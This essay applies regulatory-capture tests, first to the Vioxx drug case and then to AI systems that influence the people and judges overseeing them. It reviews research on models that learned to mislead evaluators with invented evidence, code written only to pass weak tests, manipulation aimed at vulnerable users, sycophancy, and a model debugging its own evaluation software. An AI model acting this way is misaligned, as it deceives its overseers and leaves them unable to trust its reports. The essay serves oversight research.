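| Information overload | A company supplies too much information, or information that is too complex | Officials reach the limit of what they can process | They have no time to consider other sources | They decide almost entirely on the company's information, at the public's expense |
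| Cultural capture | Officials and people in the industry share a way of thinking | Officials do not question the company's claims | They ignore or dismiss outside critics | They decide almost entirely on the company's information and opinions, at the public's expense |

The mechanisms make different assumptions about officials. The revolving door depends on self-interest, overload affects honest people with limited time, and cultural capture works through social norms. The mechanisms can also operate together. For example, an overloaded official may fall back on assumptions shared with the industry.

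### Sources and clues

Heims and Moxon read the material in chronological order to avoid judging early decisions by what everyone learned later. They started with 1,680 articles from the British media and trade press, then read 68 documents from the regulator, its advisory committees and the European medicines agency, some of which they obtained through freedom of information requests. Another 42 documents came from other British government bodies, and the last 59 were inquiry reports, court papers, medical journal discussions and earlier research. From this material they reconstructed 13 decisions about Vioxx.

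For each step of a mechanism, they listed clues the step might have left and rated each clue in two ways. *Theoretical certainty* is how strongly one would expect to find the clue if the step had happened. *Theoretical uniqueness* is how hard it would be to explain the clue any other way.

A huge submission from a company has high certainty as a clue to overload, because overload requires a lot of material or very difficult material. It has low uniqueness, because the company may simply be obeying the law. Uniqueness is high if officials repeat the company's position as fact and dismiss contrary views without giving a reason, since there are few innocent explanations. A complaint from officials that they had no time for outside submissions has low certainty, because officials overloaded with a company's data may not notice what they are missing.

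Heims and Moxon also gave their evidence two ratings. *Empirical certainty* depends on how much of the record they had been able to see. It matters most when a clue is absent, because its absence means little if much of the record is unavailable. *Empirical uniqueness* depends on whether they could trust the source. Official minutes rate higher than an interview with someone who has a reason to mislead.

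### What the Vioxx files contained

The adviser in the newspaper story was Professor Langman, an expert on painkillers who had sat on the main advisory committee since 1987. Merck recruited him as a consultant on Vioxx and funded him to lead a British trial of the drug in patients at risk of colon cancer. Langman had also praised this class of drugs in medical journals, so he stood to lose if the regulator acted harshly. (This is closer to an ordinary conflict of interest than to a revolving door, since he worked for both sides at once.)

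Langman left the room when the committee discussed the licence in 1999. When it discussed the new safety concerns in December 2001, the chair asked him to stay because of his expertise, but he had to withdraw from the decision. The committee recommended the stronger warning at that meeting.

Heims and Moxon conclude that the first two steps of the mechanism occurred but find no evidence of the third. Langman was one member of a large committee, and other groups examined the drug without him. The minutes show a consistent approach over several years, with no sudden shift towards his position. Heims and Moxon also looked at the careers of senior staff. One executive had worked for Merck, but they found no evidence that he had a direct role in the decisions on Vioxx.

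The stronger warning counts against the idea that Langman got his way. It doesn't quite rule out influence, because the committee might have gone further if he had left the room again. An adviser can help a company by turning a severe restriction into a mild one, and minutes that record only the result would look much the same whether or not that happened.

The evidence for information overload was weaker. Merck's application ran to 270 volumes, but companies have to submit data on this scale, and before approval nobody else has any. The assessment reports show that staff understood the material and pressed Merck for more information about side effects. Once the drug was on sale, the regulator also used independent studies and reports of suspected side effects. It strengthened the label largely because of studies from outside the industry, which it could not have done if it had no time for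 other sources.

Cultural capture is harder to judge. In the VIGOR trial, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart. It also dismissed observational studies that linked Vioxx to heart attacks. In such studies, researchers don't assign the treatments, so the groups may differ in other ways. The regulator took a similar view. It read the observational studies closely but kept saying it needed randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, before it could reach a firm conclusion.

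Heims and Moxon point out that most medical scientists rank randomised trials above observational studies, so the regulator could have reached this view without Merck's influence. The regulator also considered throughout the period that Merck might be wrong about naproxen. Heims and Moxon find some support for the first step of cultural capture but not for the second or third, because the regulator sought out independent studies and acted on them.

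One of their findings fits this conclusion badly. The regulator questioned observational studies less vigorously when they supported Merck's theory about naproxen than when they showed that Vioxx was dangerous. A general preference for randomised trials can't explain this difference, because a regulator that distrusts observational studies should distrust both kinds. This seems to be the best evidence of cultural capture in the article, though Heims and Moxon discuss it only briefly. It isn't proof, since the studies may have differed in quality.

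Their broader explanation is that the industry had an advantage without having captured anyone. Drug companies control most randomised trials, so a regulator that trusts such trials above all other evidence will depend on the companies' evidence. After Vioxx, the British regulator promised to be more open to observational studies.

### Putting numbers on the clues

Heims and Moxon rate their clues in words, but a calculation shows how much the ratings matter. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that an industry has captured an agency. Of 1,000 such agencies, 300 would be captured and 700 would not. The table uses invented figures for how often each finding would appear in each group.

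| Finding | Captured agencies | Uncaptured agencies | Chance of capture after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflicted adviser attended a meeting | 240 of 300 (0.8) | 350 of 700 (0.5) | 41% |
| Officials repeated the industry's view uncritically | 120 of 300 (0.4) | 35 of 700 (0.05) | 77% |
| A complete record contains no such repetition | 180 of 300 (0.6) | 665 of 700 (0.95) | 21% |

The first finding, a conflicted adviser, applies to 590 agencies, of which 240 (41%) are captured. Though newsworthy, it raises the estimate by only 11 percentage points, because half of the uncaptured agencies have a conflicted adviser too. Uncritical repetition appears in fewer than half of the captured agencies, but it is much stronger evidence because it almost never appears in the others. In Heims and Moxon's terms, it has high uniqueness.

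Suppose the investigator finds the adviser but no uncritical repetition, which is roughly what the Vioxx files contained. If the two clues are independent within each group, 144 captured agencies and about 333 uncaptured ones would fit this description. The chance of capture is then 30%, almost the same as the investigator's starting estimate.

The last row of the table also depends on a complete record. Finding no uncritical repetition in an incomplete record is only weak evidence against capture. If the surviving documents would reveal only half of the cases of uncritical repetition, finding none lowers the chance of capture to 26% instead of 21%.

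### Limits of the Vioxx study

The Vioxx record was good but incomplete. Heims and Moxon had the committees' minutes and confidential safety reports, but no full transcripts or records of informal conversations. They accept that Langman could have persuaded colleagues in those conversations. They also could not check the careers of everyone involved.

Heims and Moxon express very high confidence in their findings on overload and cultural capture, where they think the record was more complete. Their confidence is reasonable for overload, since a long list of independent studies in an official report is good evidence that somebody considered them. It is less convincing for cultural capture, because minutes record what people argued about, and an assumption that everyone in the room shares may never come up. Heims and Moxon themselves report that the regulator did not consider whether Merck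 might be withholding data, a suspicion that arose later and nobody substantiated.

Other routes of influence remain possible. The label changed more than six months after the committee recommended a stronger warning. Heims and Moxon note that drug companies are notorious for delaying such changes, and they allow that pressure from Merck may have played a part. They found no sign that the regulator's dependence on industry fees affected its decisions on Vioxx, but fees could influence how an agency works without a detectable effect on any one decision. Abraham and Davis had earlier put more weight on corporate bias and found British regulators unusually tolerant of drug risks. Heims and Moxon accept that one could read the Vioxx decisions that way, but think it may be too simple, because the regulator believed the drug spared patients dangerous stomach bleeding.

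Merck also influenced doctors directly, through promotional material that steered their attention away from the heart risks. Earlier studies had found that changes to official product information had little effect on prescribing. The regulator may therefore have made an honest decision that gave patients little protection.

Heims and Moxon chose Vioxx because it had ended badly and many people already blamed capture. That makes it a good test of a famous accusation, but one case can't show how often drug regulators are captured, and a search that starts from disasters will miss captured decisions that harmed people less visibly. The choice also leaves the study with a thin model of the public interest, because the harm shows that the decisions turned out badly but not what a careful regulator should have done in 2001 with the evidence available then. A useful next step would be to look for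 the same clues in the same agency's files on a drug it restricted early.

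## What would have to be shown to say that an AI system had shaped its overseers

In the Vioxx case, Merck could argue with the regulator, but the company was easy to distinguish from the drug under review. An AI system can itself explain its work to the person deciding whether to approve it, and the explanation may change the decision.

Carpenter and Moss wrote their three-part test for industries and agencies. Writers on capture and AI, such as Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues, usually treat the company as the captor. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), comes closer to treating the system as the captor. It lists regulatory capture among the risks of simplifying the information a system takes in. If driverless cars that track only the road itself came to dominate a city's traffic,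 their sensors would become the main source of information about the streets, and the city might start redesigning the streets to suit them. In the paper's words, this would "co-opt the authority of independent agencies". The paper doesn't use the three-part test, so applying it to an AI system is a proposal, and each part needs some adjustment.

### Overseers and the standard they apply

An overseer is any person, institution or automated judge whose job is to evaluate, approve, correct or regulate an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of human oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one scan, a system designer looks for declining performance over many scans, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

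Developers have other overseers too. Paid raters compare a model's answers, and their choices become the reward in training. Automated judges, which are other AI models, approve or reject work that people have no time to read. Outside evaluators and auditors run tests. Regulators may get involved only after something goes wrong, when they need to find out why. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a generative AI is likely to give a plausible response, which may not be the true explanation.

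The first part of the test is to establish what the oversight was for. This is often easier than establishing the purpose of a government agency, because somebody has written a rating guide, a test protocol or a constitution (a document that sets out how a model should behave). The stated purpose still has to be defeasible, so a guide consisting only of "approve good answers" would not be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a much clearer standard. AI judges checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria, such as budget, food and service, and each faulty recommendation failed exactly one criterion. Most real standards are less clear, since two careful raters can disagree about which answer is more honest.

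A developer's rating guide does not necessarily serve the public interest. A guide might tell raters to favour answers that keep customers subscribing, and a system that led them to ignore that instruction could benefit the public. An investigator who finds that raters departed from such a guide can say that something shaped their judgments, but needs a further argument to call it capture.

### Whose interests the shift serves

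The second part of the original test requires a shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's. It is doubtful whether an AI system has interests, but an investigator can avoid that question by naming an outcome instead of an interest. The outcome may be one that the system's training rewarded or one that the system pursues in practice.

What an AI system learns to pursue can differ from what its training rewarded. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss an AI that learned to play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and kept going to the end. Its training had rewarded getting the coin, but it had learned to pursue the end of the level. Similarly, a system whose training rewarded correct answers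 might learn to pursue approval.

The investigator should name the outcome before looking at the overseers' judgments, to avoid the tautology that Noll warned about in searches for winners. The direction of the change also matters. Chen and colleagues found that detailed accounts of how an AI had checked its work made some AI judges reject more correct work, which would not help a system seeking approval.

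Separating the system's influence from the developer's is harder, because the developer chose the reward, often wrote the guide and may pay the evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate. One of its examples is Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before the release of Llama 4. A company that can choose its best-scoring variant can improve its ranking even if no model has changed how anyone judges responses.

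Removing the company's name from some of the material would help separate the company's influence from the system's. If overseers approve less work when the name is missing but the system's explanations are still there, the company's reputation was probably influencing them. This test can't separate the two influences if the developer deliberately trained the system to win overseers over. In that case, the system is working much like the developer's lobbyist, and the claim of capture should be made against the developer.

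### Intention in a machine

The third part requires action and intent. Action is fairly easy to document if the developer keeps logs of what the system wrote. Ward and colleagues define intent in a way that does not depend on whether the system is conscious. Roughly, an agent takes an action intending an outcome if it would have had no reason to take that action had the outcome been certain anyway.

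In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of her car is a side effect, even though he foresees it.

The formal version compares the agent's behaviour, π, with an alternative, π′. The agent intends an outcome *Y* if

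E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have left it],

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. *U* is the agent's utility, which for a trained system might be its reward, and E is the expected value.

Suppose a system has written a faulty program and gets a reward of 1 if a reviewer approves it. The reviewer approves whenever they believe the program works. A plain explanation convinces them 60% of the time and a reassuring one 90%, so the system writes the reassuring one, for an expected reward of 0.9. If the plain explanation would leave the reviewer with the same belief as the reassuring one, its expected reward would also be 0.9, so the system intended the belief. Suppose the reassuring explanation also takes longer to read. If only the reading time were made the same, the plain explanation's expected reward would still be 0.6, so the longer reading time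 is a side effect.

This definition suits the third part of the test reasonably well, provided the investigator asks only whether the system intended to change the overseer's judgment. Asking whether it intended to harm the public would be too strict, because a company that lobbies for a cheaper rule may regard the harm to the public much as Bob regards Alice's car.

Nobody can read a real system's utility and beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The investigator makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system always adapts in the best way for its goals and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting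 once the user had said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues see two possibilities. The extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, in which case it had no such intention. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

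Telling a system that its work is certain to pass raises the same difficulty, because the message may also suggest that the system is being tested. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language models change their register when the context suggests an evaluation, and describes such a system as "performing for the auditor".

### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask when a system's influence on people amounts to manipulation. They identify four things that a definition might include:

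- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence serves some objective.
- Covertness: people do not know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

All four are hard to measure. A system may never act on an incentive, just as a company may never act on a motive. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires a baseline, and people change their minds for many reasons, often for the better.

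Carpenter and Moss's test doesn't require covertness, because an industry can capture an agency openly. An AI system could likewise wear down a reviewer who knows exactly what it is doing, so an investigator doesn't need to prove that it acted covertly. By contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them, and measures its effects by changes in the user's beliefs. A change in an overseer's beliefs is weak evidence of manipulation without a known right answer, since a good explanation ought to change beliefs too.

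### When training rewards influence that nothing intended

If raters prefer answers that sound authoritative, including some wrong ones, training on their choices will make the system sound authoritative more often. This can happen even if the system planned nothing and the developer wanted only accurate answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar loop in which tired overseers approve an AI agent's plan because its rationale is fluent, and training on those approvals can reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseers' judgment.

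Carroll and colleagues see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. Requiring intent makes a finding of manipulation depend on something nobody agrees how to measure, but without that requirement a system could count as manipulative for something it did once while trying actions at random. Laws differ on a similar question, since manipulation of financial markets must be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

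It seems best to report such cases as rewarded influence and say that nobody has shown intent. A developer could check for rewarded influence by training two copies of a system, one on overseers' approvals and one on known correct answers. If only the first copy developed the reassuring style, and that style won approval for faulty work, then rewarding approval would be the likely cause. This would establish the causal half of the third part of the test, but it would not show that the system had captured its overseers in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

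Even if an AI system influenced its overseers without intending to, the influence could still become capture by the developer. A company that learns its training reward is having this effect, and keeps the reward because more approvals are good for business, supplies the intent that the system lacked. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers are responsible for the safety of their systems whether or not the systems have intentions.

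### Other explanations to exclude

Overseers may approve more of a system's work for reasons other than capture by the system. The table lists the main ones. Pressure from the developer may be improper, but if it explains the increase in approvals, the system is not responsible.

| What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|
| The system was right | Regrade the approved work against known answers |
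| The overseers learned | Give them new cases without the system's explanations and see whether they have become more accurate |
| Somebody changed the standard openly | Find the dated revision and apply both versions to the same cases |
| The developer pressed for leniency | Read its contracts and correspondence, and repeat some reviews without its name |
| The tests changed | Run the old tests on the new system |

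The last explanation is easy to overlook when AI agents help with an audit. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that a fall in observed failures may come from a changed detector or an outdated generator of test attacks. It recommends recording each version of the auditing agents, their prompts, and the system they audit.

### A study that could settle a case

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the design for testing whether an AI system can influence the people grading its work. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had raters judge the accuracy of AI-written sentences, using 1,918 examples with known labels. Separate groups saw different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. For example, some saw only search results and quoted evidence, while others also saw its verdict and confidence. The study did not test whether a system can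 influence its own graders, because the fact-checker was assisting the raters, who were not grading it. An investigator could test this by showing raters the explanations given by the system they are grading.

In an invented example, a system writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 work and 200 are faulty. Graders identify the faulty ones with hidden tests, without seeing the system's explanations or the reviewers' decisions. The investigator randomly assigns reviewers to three groups. The first sees only the programs, the second also sees the system's explanations, and the third sees the programs with explanations written by a different model.

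| What reviewers saw | Working programs approved (of 800) | Faulty programs approved (of 200) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 720 | 60 | 860 |
| With the system's explanation | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| With another model's explanation | 744 | 70 | 874 |

The system's explanations leave overall accuracy at 86%, but reviewers catch only 50% of the faulty programs with them, compared with 70% on their own, and wrongly approve 40 more. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 21 to 59. To avoid missing such a change, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI got wrong. They caution that their own comparisons between people with and without AI help do not establish cause, which would require random assignment.

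Chen and colleagues' method separates a judge's ability to tell good work from bad, called sensitivity, from the threshold of doubt at which the judge rejects something. In the example, sensitivity falls only slightly, from 1.81 to 1.64 standard deviations, while the threshold moves 0.44 standard deviations toward approval. The reviewers have mainly become more lenient, so recalibrating them might help more than replacing them with better programmers.

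The other model's explanations add only 10 wrong approvals, so the remaining 30 seem to come from something about this system's explanations rather than from the presence of an explanation. The cause could still be innocent, such as a clearer writing style.

Whether the change is harmful depends on how wrong approvals are weighed against wrong rejections, because reviewers with the system's explanations also approve 40 more working programs. If the two errors are equally harmful, the explanations do no net harm. If the programs control medical equipment and a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the total harm rises from 680 to 1,040, counting each wrong rejection as 1.

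The study also does not prove intent. To test for it, the investigator could add a fourth group, with explanations the same system writes after the investigator tells it that a fixed rule will approve its program whatever it writes. If those explanations led to only 65 wrong approvals, the system would have been less persuasive when persuasion had no effect on the outcome, which is the kind of change Ward and colleagues look for in their behavioural test. To control for the wording of the message, the investigator could add a fifth group, with explanations the system writes after a similar message about something irrelevant, such as a guaranteed backup of the program.

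Even then, the study would show what the system can do to reviewers, but not that it has repeatedly done so at a particular company. Showing that would require the company's own records. New graders could apply the original standard to decisions from before and after the system arrived, with dates and explanations removed. These graders should come from outside the company. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses government agencies' use of AI, warns that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review, and graders who have spent a year reading the system's explanations may have the same problem.

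### Strong, weak and corrosive capture of overseers

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, strong capture would leave people worse off than no oversight at all. One reason is that poorly designed oversight can, as Gaube and colleagues warn, create an illusion of control.

Suppose users would catch 60% of the 200 faulty programs if they knew nobody had checked them, leaving 80 to cause trouble. When a reviewer has approved a program, users relax and catch only 10% of the faults. The table does not include the cost of the reviewers or the loss from rejecting programs that work.

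| Oversight | Faulty programs approved | Faulty programs that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Uncaptured | 60 | 54 |
| Weakly captured | 80 | 72 |
| Strongly captured | 100 | 90 |

The grade depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the company would not release unreviewed programs, the faulty ones would cause no trouble, but nobody would have the working ones either, and the comparison would have to include the value of those working programs.

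Corrosive capture would loosen the standard over time. Reviewers might start by approving 30% of faulty programs, with the rate rising by 2 percentage points each quarter as the company trains new reviewers on the previous quarter's decisions. After ten quarters they would be approving 50%. Comparing one quarter with the next would usually miss the change, because with 200 faulty programs in each, chance alone often produces a larger difference. The company could detect the change by keeping a fixed set of cases with their original grades and regularly asking reviewers to grade them again.

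Automated judges allow a better comparison of past and present judgments than agencies do. A developer can save an old judge and run it on this year's work, whereas the railroad commissioners of 1890 could not be brought back to decide a case from 1920. If the old judge rejects work that the new one approves under the same written standard, blind graders can determine which judge is applying the standard correctly.

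## Experiments and deployment records on AI systems influencing those who judge them

In 2024, two experiments tested whether models that learn from people's approval also learn to win approval for bad work, one using paid evaluators and the other using simulated users.

### Approval of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model on people's ratings. People are too slow to rate everything, so a second AI, called a reward model, usually learns to imitate their ratings and gives most of the rewards. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes for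 each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF | Rise in approval of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
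| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

The rises are in percentage points, and the last column counts only tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The models barely became more accurate. On the stories, they learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programs, they wrote faulty code that still passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

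These results seem to meet the first two parts of the test. Each task had a correct answer that didn't depend on the evaluator's opinion, and approvals moved toward the outcome that training rewarded. Comparing each model with its earlier version also gives some evidence of the cause. But Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended by the developers, and they did not test whether the models aimed to change what evaluators believed, so the results show rewarded influence but not intent. They also don't show that the evaluators lowered their standards, since the same people might have judged another model's work as accurately as before.

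*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious flaws in the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software let the model see only about 480. The critics estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. If neither model can tell which answer is right, training can reward little except a convincing argument.

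The critics then gave both of them the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would score 50%). The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, which their own evidence does not fully support. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer became less accurate as its reward rose, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must explain part of the difference.

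Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that real evaluators often have limited information too. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since busy reviewers approve work without reading everything behind it, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the questions.

The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although they found that the software had cut short about 30% of the programming problems. The original experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead paid evaluators who have a reason to be careful, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

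### Training on users' ratings

Companies also train models on feedback from the public, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These users do part of an overseer's job when a developer turns their clicks into rewards.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

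Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an auditor reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, there is a 36% chance that none of those users is vulnerable and the model appears well behaved. A model trained on the approvals of a few hundred professional reviewers might similarly learn which of them were easiest to convince, though this experiment did not test that.

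The targeting is somewhat better evidence of intent than anything in Wen and colleagues' results, because the models used the tactic where it would work and not elsewhere. A system that manipulates people to win their approval would behave roughly this way. But training could also have taught the models to respond to certain cues in a conversation without aiming to change what the user thought. The users were also simulated, so the experiment shows what such rewards can teach a model, but not how many real people would fall for the tactic.

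The critics of the first experiment accept this second risk. They think feedback from paid raters is less likely than feedback from ordinary users to teach a model to mislead, and they say that training on users' feedback has already caused this problem in deployed products. Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the study of simulated users, advised the critics.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

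OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company wrote that this and several other changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may together have tipped the model toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that, before the launch, some of OpenAI's testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But users responded well to it in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of people, and OpenAI released it.

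On the three-part test, there is some evidence of capture, but the case is incomplete. OpenAI had written principles for how its models should behave, and it later said it had not intended the new behaviour. It released the model anyway, partly because the model pleased the users whose ratings had helped to train it. The same kind of approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to launch. The evidence of cause is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of what went wrong. OpenAI could test the cause by retraining the model without the new reward.

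Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to win over the people who approved it, and the testers who had doubts seem to have kept them. As with the drug Elevidys, the people who examined the product closely had reservations, and someone above them approved it anyway. Carpenter and Moss also require a consistent or repeated pattern, whereas the update was a single decision that OpenAI began to reverse within days. The update is a good example of rewarded influence on a developer's decision, but calling it capture would stretch the term.

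In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Replacing an old model with a new one is normally a product decision. Unless OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4o was unsafe to offer, restoring it did not break any standard of oversight, so the claim that the model's influence on its users protected it fails the first part of the test.

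The protests also have an ordinary explanation, since many people preferred the old model and had not expected to lose it. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so users were not demanding that version back. To argue for capture, an investigator would need to show that GPT-4o had encouraged people to campaign for it, or at least that the users it flattered most were the most likely to protest. OpenAI's conversation logs might contain such evidence. Without it, the August episode is a weaker case than the April one, because it shows that a company gave in to its customers but not that the model helped persuade them.

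### Persuading the public

Two studies from 2026 measured how far AI systems can change people's opinions when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults discussed a policy with either an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the policies and had paid time to research them. The AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters and 7 for professional canvassers.

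Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked little better than inaccurate ones. People who heard more inaccurate claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had lied.

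Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

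The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant on its own, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who encountered the argument, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

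Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect this kind of persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions every month and look for changes in the answers.

Both studies give strong evidence of causation because the researchers assigned people at random. They are much weaker evidence of capture, because there is no correct opinion on basic income to measure a harmful shift against, and the systems argued because researchers had told them to.

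### From the public to trained reviewers

Neither the 1 point nor the 21 points is an estimate of how much an AI system could sway a professional reviewer, because reviewers differ from the public in ways that could make them harder or easier to influence.

The main reason to expect more resistance from reviewers is that they usually judge facts, which they can check. A programmer who doubts an explanation can run the program. Knowledge may also help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI led human persuaders by about 7 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. But that difference is modest, and it concerns the AI's lead over people rather than its total effect. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had experience with the language and could run their own tests, but they still approved more faulty programs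 after the model's training. They had only ten minutes for each program, and many real reviewers are also short of time.

Reviewers, however, are more exposed than the people who talked to Velez and colleagues' chatbot. The chatbot had to wait for people to mention money or jobs, whereas a reviewer's job is to read what the model wrote about its own work. In a smaller experiment within the same project, closer to the reviewer's situation, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced view or, without saying so, a favourable one. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. Three weeks later the effect was still 0.10 standard deviations.

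Fading also matters less for a reviewer than for a voter. A voter persuaded in January may change their mind by November, but a reviewer who approves a model's release has already made the decision, even if the model's argument no longer seems convincing a few days later.

If the volume of information persuades people, reviewers might protect themselves by limiting the length of a model's explanations or by reading the work before the explanation. The danger resembles the information overload that Heims and Moxon looked for in the Vioxx files. Hackenburg and colleagues' result makes a length limit worth trying, but they studied opinions about policy. An experiment with reviewers would also have to check whether shorter explanations left out anything the reviewers needed to know.

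### Models that repair their own tests

A model can affect its own evaluation by helping to build or repair the tests, without persuading anyone. One of the clearest disclosures concerns Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, in 2026. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, includes Peter Wildeford's remark that Anthropic had used the model to debug its own evaluation software under time pressure. Wildeford quotes the company's acknowledgment of "a potential risk where a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure" that measures its capabilities.

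This statement describes an opportunity and doesn't give a measured effect on any test score, so by itself it meets none of the three parts of the test. It is closer to the drilling regulator's adoption of the oil industry's own safety practices, which gave the industry a way to weaken the rules but did not show that the industry had done so.

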